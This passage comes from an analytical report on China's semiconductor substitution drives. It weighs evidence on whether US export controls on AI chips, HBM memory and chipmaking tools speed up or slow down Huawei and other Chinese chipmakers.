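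However, the data cover only direct cash payments, so they leave out the Big Fund's share purchases, cheap loans, tax relief and import limits. The economists call their analysis largely descriptive, so the slower growth may be a reason for the subsidies instead of a result of them. Sales per worker can also be a misleading measure of productivity. If a company spends its subsidy on cutting prices to win customers, its sales per worker fall and it looks less productive, even if its factory runs better. A government that wants market share would still consider that company a success.

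Other studies of Chinese subsidies disagree with one another. Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of the same state fund for small technology companies. One matched recipients with similar companies and found that recipients had more patents, new products and exports. The other used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second design is usually more convincing, because such applicants differ little except in whether they got the money. *Picking winners in China* found that subsidies lowered companies' economic performance but promoted innovation in higher-technology industries, and innovation is closer to what Beijing wants from chipmakers.

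Foreign experience is mixed too. In 1996, Beason and Weinstein found no relationship between Japan's industrial policy and productivity growth in the industries it supported. But Nathan Lane found that the industries South Korea's government chose in its heavy-industry drive of the 1970s kept growing faster after the support ended. In *Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur describe a mixed record for national shipbuilding programmes in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China.

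Together, the studies suggest that Chinese subsidies can increase companies' market share, often at a poor financial return, but they provide little evidence that subsidies reliably make companies better at what they do.

### The cases side by side

The dates below are approximate, and several depend on what one counts as the start or the frontier.

| Case | Start | Gap at the start | Years to half the home market | Years to the world frontier |
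|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShenWei supercomputer chips | 2006 | several years | not reached | 10, in one machine |
| LCD panels | 2003 | about 3 years | 10 to 15 | about 15 |
| Flash memory (YMTC) | 2016 | about 4 years | probably not reached | 6 |
| High-speed trains | 2004 | 40 years | about 3 | 6 to 13 |
| Car batteries (CATL) | 2011 | a few years | about 5, with other Chinese makers | 6 to 8 |
| C919 airliner | 2008 | about 20 years | not reached | not reached |
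| Korean DRAM (Samsung) | 1983 | about 4 years | sold mostly abroad | 9 |
| Soviet mainframes | 1967 | about 5 years | about 10 | never |
| AI accelerators (Ascend) | 2019 | none on paper | about 6, with other Chinese makers | not reached, about 4 years behind |

Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910 of 2019, did about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the V100, Nvidia's best accelerator at the time. TSMC made it on one of the most advanced processes then available. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei went from level with Nvidia to about four years behind, even as its share of the Chinese market grew.

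The conditions differed as much as the results:

| Case | Foreign tools and know-how | Speed of the frontier | Main customers | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD panels | bought freely | moderate | makers of televisions and phones | state, 50% to 70% of investment |
| Flash memory | bought freely until 2022 | fast | makers of phones and computers | mostly state funds |
| High-speed trains | in the contract | slow | one state railway | state |
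| Car batteries | bought freely | moderate | carmakers | state, through car subsidies |
| C919 airliner | bought as finished parts | slow | state airlines | state, $49 to $72 billion |
| Korean DRAM | bought freely | fast | American computer makers | Samsung, with state help |
| Soviet mainframes | mostly blocked | fast | state bodies, by allocation | state |
| AI accelerators | best tools and memory blocked | very fast | Chinese internet and AI companies | state and private investors |

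When the frontier moves fast, access to foreign tools and know-how best separates quick successes from slow or failed drives. Samsung and YMTC caught up in six to nine years using the same machines as their rivals, while Soviet computer makers, who could not buy their rivals' machines, never caught up. Huawei and YMTC provide stronger evidence than comparisons between countries, because the company and the product stayed the same while access changed. Both companies did better relative to their rivals before they lost access.

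A country that starts very far behind can still catch up if the leading technology improves slowly, as happened with trains. The fastest trains in regular service ran at about 300 kilometres an hour in the 1990s and run at about 350 today. By contrast, Nvidia's FP4 speed rose 2.6 times between two chips about a year apart.

Even together, these two conditions are not enough. The C919 had both foreign parts and a slow-moving technological frontier, but COMAC builds too few aircraft to learn quickly, and regulators have to approve every important change. Panel and battery makers produce millions of units and can test a process change within weeks. Accelerators are somewhere in between. Huawei makes more than a million a year, but SMIC takes months to process a wafer, so the results of each change take months to see.

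China's AI chipmakers benefit from demanding customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are rich and technically strong, and they compete with foreign companies that have better chips, so they complain about faults and sometimes fix them. Soviet ministries faced no comparable pressure. China's home market is also far larger than the one Samsung had in 1983. The chipmakers' weak points are blocked access to chipmaking tools, the speed at which leading chips improve, and software. Software hardly mattered for panels, memory chips or batteries, because buyers can switch suppliers with little extra work.

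Judging by these earlier drives, Chinese chips were likely to take a high share of the home market within a few years, and they largely have. Parity with foreign chips by 2028 would be unusual, because only one case in the table, ShenWei's chips, reached a fast-moving frontier without access to the best tools, and only in one machine on one test.

### Choosing the cases

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember industries that succeeded or failed dramatically. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) attributes most of China's gains to a protected home market, large scale and subsidies. The successful industries had these advantages, but so did many that failed.

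In an invented example, a government runs 20 substitution drives and protects the home market in 16 of them. Five of the 16 protected drives succeed, as does one of the four unprotected drives, so the success rates are close, at 31% and 25%. Someone who studies only the six successes, however, finds that 83% had protection and concludes that protection works.

Flash and DRAM look quick only when counted from 2016. China first tried to build a DRAM industry in the 1990s through Hua Hong's joint venture with the Japanese company NEC, which gave up on DRAM after prices collapsed in 2001, and SMIC left the same business in 2008. Counting from that first attempt, Chinese memory took more than 20 years.

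Studies of many companies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Branstetter and colleagues include weak companies as well as strong ones, but only those listed on a stock exchange. Barwick and colleagues count the shipyards that closed, but they studied an industry in which China became the world leader. Rankings have the same flaw. Tom's Hardware reports that China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to the TOP500 around 2021, so it was absent from the top of the list until LineShine partly because it chose not to publicize its machines.

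A fairer sample would be a list written before the results were known. Made in China 2025 comes close, since the government named its target industries in 2015. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a review for the US Congress, examined ten of the plan's technologies and found that China had met or exceeded many of its targets, missed others and made significant gains in most sectors. That record is better than the list of failed chip projects suggests. The sample is still biased, because planners tend to pick industries in which they already see a chance of success. China also missed the plan's chip target by a wide margin.

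## Whether export controls slow or speed up domestic chips

American officials wanted the export controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that they speed it up. The effect probably depends on the kind of control. Bans on finished chips have helped Chinese companies sell their own, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines have reduced how many good chips those companies can make.

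### The case that controls speed up Chinese chips

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, presents him as the leading voice of those who think tighter controls would only bring Chinese self-reliance sooner. René Haas, the chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, and the technology analyst Dan Wang have made similar arguments. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in March 2025 that blockades lead to breakthroughs. The argument has five premises:

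1. Before the controls, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and bought few domestic ones.
2. The controls made Nvidia's chips illegal or risky to depend on, so those companies turned to Huawei and Cambricon.
3. Their money pays for research and factories, and their complaints tell engineers what to fix.
4. Chinese chips therefore improve faster than they would have in open competition.
5. If Washington had kept selling, Chinese companies would have stayed dependent on American hardware and software.

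Tech Policy Press, an American policy site, supports the second premise, noting that AI data centres take years to plan, so their owners need a reliable supplier. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* supports the third, arguing that a protected home market lets Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research.

Several of these people have something to gain. Huang ran a company that wanted to sell to China, and Chinese officials would like Washington to believe its controls are useless.

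### The case that controls slow them down

1. A competitive accelerator needs dense logic dies and a lot of fast memory.
2. Only a few foreign companies make these parts or the machines behind them, and the controls stop those companies from supplying Huawei.
3. China needs years to replace them, however much it spends.
4. Huawei's chips are therefore weaker and fewer than they would otherwise have been.

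Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. David Feith, a former White House official, writes for the Hudson Institute that Chinese chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, makes the more modest claim that good controls raise China's costs and lengthen its timelines.

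The AI company Anthropic wants tighter controls for a related reason. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic thinks AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI, so a lead in computing power over the next few years could matter far more than a lead later. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so, like Nvidia, it has a commercial interest in the policy.

The first argument is mostly about demand and the second mostly about supply, so both can be right. More customers raise a chipmaker's output only if it can get the parts it needs to make more chips.

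### Money, orders and feedback

Chinese chipmakers' earnings have grown. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier, and its profit nearly tripled to $479 million, according to James, whose headline says American sanctions gave it "a captive AI market". SMIC's profit rose 123% in the third quarter. Cambricon lost money every year until 2024, then earned about 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 as its revenue grew more than fortyfold. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026.

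It is less clear how much of this growth the controls caused. Much of SMIC's growth came from older kinds of chip, for which demand has risen worldwide. Cambricon's sales rose sharply while Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, although the controls had already kept out better chips. The sums are also small beside Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which ran at $12 billion every ten days in its latest reported quarter.

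For now, though, extra demand mainly raises Huawei's prices, because the company cannot get enough parts. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, Ma reports. If captive customers do speed up production, most of the effect should therefore come after 2028, when factories funded by today's profits are running.

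The evidence on feedback from AI companies is better. Even Epoch AI accepts that Chinese AI companies could help Huawei improve its software, as DeepSeek has begun to do. But it thinks this process is at an early stage and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Chinese policy before the controls

Beijing set its goal of leading the world in chips eight years before the first broad controls, and half of the national chip fund's capital predates them. So the controls cannot have started the state's effort, though they may have enlarged it.

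Export controls probably changed companies' behaviour more than the government's. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that Chinese companies and research organisations had been less committed than the government to replacing American technology, and that the controls brought them into line. This fits the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Eight years of state money had done little to change what Chinese AI companies bought.

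### Beijing's refusal of chips it could have had

When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again and then the H200, Beijing discouraged or blocked most purchases. This is evidence against Huang's fifth premise, which implies that China would stay dependent on American chips if Washington allowed sales. Since 2025 the Chinese government has itself been giving domestic chipmakers captive customers, and Washington cannot undo that by approving more exports.

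Supporters of Huang's view can reply that Beijing acted this way because the earlier controls had shown how quickly Washington could cut China off. This is plausible, since before 2022 the Chinese government let Nvidia dominate the market, although it had been willing to keep foreign battery makers out. But this would only show that Huang was right about the past. If the controls have already destroyed Beijing's trust, lifting them now would not restore the old dependence.

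Chinese industry figures tend to agree. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told Ma that substitution was "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightened or eased its rules. If he is right, the controls make little difference to the direction of Chinese policy, which weakens the case of both American camps.

### Finished chips, memory and tools

The argument that controls backfire is strongest for finished chips. Banning Nvidia's products removes Huawei's best competitor without making Huawei's factories any less capable. The ban hurts China's AI developers, who get less computing power.

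The argument that export controls speed up domestic chips is much weaker for memory. In the last month before the ban, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China, enough to put about 90 million gigabytes into finished chips if one package in five fails. The accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would contain only 23 million gigabytes. Samsung was rushing to beat the deadline, so a normal month would have brought in less, but unrestricted imports would still have let Huawei make many more good chips. CXMT now has customers who cannot legally buy from Samsung, yet two years after the ban it is only beginning limited production of HBM3E.

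Chinese officials also apparently think the HBM controls hurt the domestic chip industry. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they wanted Washington to ease those controls as part of a trade deal. That same summer, they were discouraging companies from buying the H20. A government that wants its own chip industry to grow would turn down finished foreign chips but ask for the memory needed to make its own.

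Export controls on chipmaking tools have helped Chinese toolmakers win customers, except in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics, China's main maker of lithography machines, says its machines have helped process more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories, but that figure is for "dry" machines. The finest deep-ultraviolet (DUV) layers need immersion machines, which print smaller features by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

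The tool controls also have large gaps. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. If SMIC's output grows because it could still buy and upgrade Dutch machines, that growth reflects loose controls and isn't evidence on whether strict ones backfire.

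Export controls barely touch the machines used to stack chips, yet Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies are therefore replacing foreign tools they can still buy, though fear of future controls may be part of the reason.

Selling freely to China can also help Chinese rivals. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, whose factory in China helped build a supply chain that now also serves its Chinese competitors. The paper does not say that export controls would have prevented the rise of China's electric cars.

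| Controls on | How they help Chinese chipmakers | How they hurt them | Likely effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | remove the best competitor | leave developers with less computing power to share with domestic hardware teams | faster |
| Memory | give CXMT buyers for its HBM | limit how many good accelerators Huawei can make | slower |
| Tools | give Chinese toolmakers customers | keep SMIC from using EUV | slower for accelerators, faster for toolmakers |
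| Foreign foundries | bring SMIC orders | cut Huawei off from TSMC's best processes | slower |

### Why nobody can run the comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese chips would have developed without them, and other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls, and demand for accelerators rose everywhere. Beijing also increased its support.

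The controls had gaps and kept changing, so Huawei's record since 2022 partly reflects stockpiled foreign memory and dies and is a poor guide to what tight controls would do. Washington also tends to restrict the strongest companies, which might have grown quickly without the controls.

Economists deal with the last problem by comparing affected companies with similar ones that escaped:

effect = (change at affected companies) − (change at similar, unaffected companies)

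For example, if affected companies go from 10 patents a year to 16 while the others go from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is 3 patents a year. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the controls.

### What three studies found

In 2006 the United States proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods that the Chinese military might use, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

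The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. These companies then spent 49% more on research and applied for 41% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers applied for 361% more patents in the restricted technologies, but that would take a hundred suppliers from only about 2 such patents a year to about 9.

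Washington kept the goods with the greatest military value on the list, and Beijing may have been supporting the same technologies for its own reasons. But most of the extra innovation came from companies that the state did not own, which makes it less likely that Beijing's support explains it.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compared 182 Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. It found that being put on the list reduced both the number and the quality of a company's patents. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents lost less, which may apply to Huawei.

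*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied companies' finances and employment instead of patents. Across its sample of 149 listed companies, revenue fell by 58% and employment by 33% on average, but solvency did not change significantly. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing. The sample includes only companies that kept reporting accounts for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that failed quickly. Huawei's revenue also fell, by 29% in 2021, the year after it lost access to TSMC, but was close to its old level by 2024.

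| Study | Type of control | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | certain goods for military use | 2013 | more research and patents, especially related patents at suppliers |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 2021 | fewer and weaker patents at listed companies, slightly more in fields that supply them |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2024 | smaller companies that mostly survive |

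The first two studies disagree less than they seem to. The 2007 rule cut companies off from particular goods, and the companies responded by working on alternatives. The Entity List cuts a company off from nearly all American technology and scares away research partners, losses that are harder to make up for. Both studies found more patents further up the supply chain, which is consistent with the gains of Chinese toolmakers.

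None of the three studies examines the controls on AI chips, HBM or chipmaking tools. Patents are also a weak measure, because a company can patent a way of stacking memory long before it can make the stacks at a good yield. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra innovation lasted or made companies more productive.

### Sales lost by American companies

Opponents of the controls also argue that they weaken American chipmakers, which would shrink the American lead over Chinese companies. In *Decoupling Risks*, an ITIF report, Long (2025) models a complete halt to American chip sales to China. In this scenario, American companies lose about $77 billion in the first year, but Chinese companies gain only about $9 billion of it, and most of the rest goes to South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. The Chinese share would be much larger for accelerators, because few companies outside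 the United States and China sell good substitutes.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. Nvidia's recent growth with very little revenue from China also suggests it can pay for research without Chinese customers.

### What each side predicts for 2027 to 2030

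The dispute is partly about time. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics centre ICLE, treats it as a disagreement over timelines and predictions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. Someone can accept that and still support the controls to gain a few years' delay.

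Rhodium Group has modelled how the gap in computing power might develop. It divides the computing power installed in the United States by the amount available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the other it enforces strict limits on rentals, smuggling and H200 exports. These are the gaps in 2030:

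| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

On Rhodium Group's figures, if the controls backfired as strongly as possible, with strict ones causing fast growth in Chinese production and loose ones causing slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold either way. In 2027, strict controls would still leave China further behind, with a 12-fold gap instead of a sevenfold one. By 2030, even this strong a backfire would cancel out the benefit to the United States but not reverse it. The backfire would matter more afterwards, because China would enter the 2030s with a much larger chip industry.

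For domestic chips alone, Epoch AI has made the clearest forecasts. Those who think the controls speed up Chinese chips have published few numbers. Xiang, for example, expects "substantially greater breakthroughs" within three years. The thresholds in the third column below are therefore a rough guess at what their argument would need:

| What to watch | Late 2026 | If controls mainly speed up Chinese chips | If controls mainly slow them down |
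|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, per chip | about 4 years | under 3 years by 2030 | 3 to 4 years until at least 2030 |
| Huawei's yearly computing power, as a share of Nvidia's | under 4% | above 10% by 2030 | about 1% in 2028 with Chinese HBM only; 3% to 5% in 2030 if Chinese memory grows very fast |
| SMIC's best process | 7 nm class | denser than 5 nm class before 2030 | no denser than 5 nm class before 2030 |
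| Chinese developers' choice for training when Nvidia's chips are available | Nvidia | often Huawei | still Nvidia |

The last row is the best test of the feedback premise because it depends much more on how good Huawei's chips and software have become than on how many chips Huawei can make. Market share would be a poor test because both sides expect it to rise.

Early evidence may come in 2027. Large foreign data centres that already rent advanced chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get an American licence. If Washington refuses many of them, Chinese companies will immediately want more domestic accelerators. If Huawei's deliveries then rise well above what its memory supply seemed to allow, Epoch AI's account of Huawei's limits would need revising. If prices and waiting times rise instead, the controls will have given Huawei more customers than it can serve.
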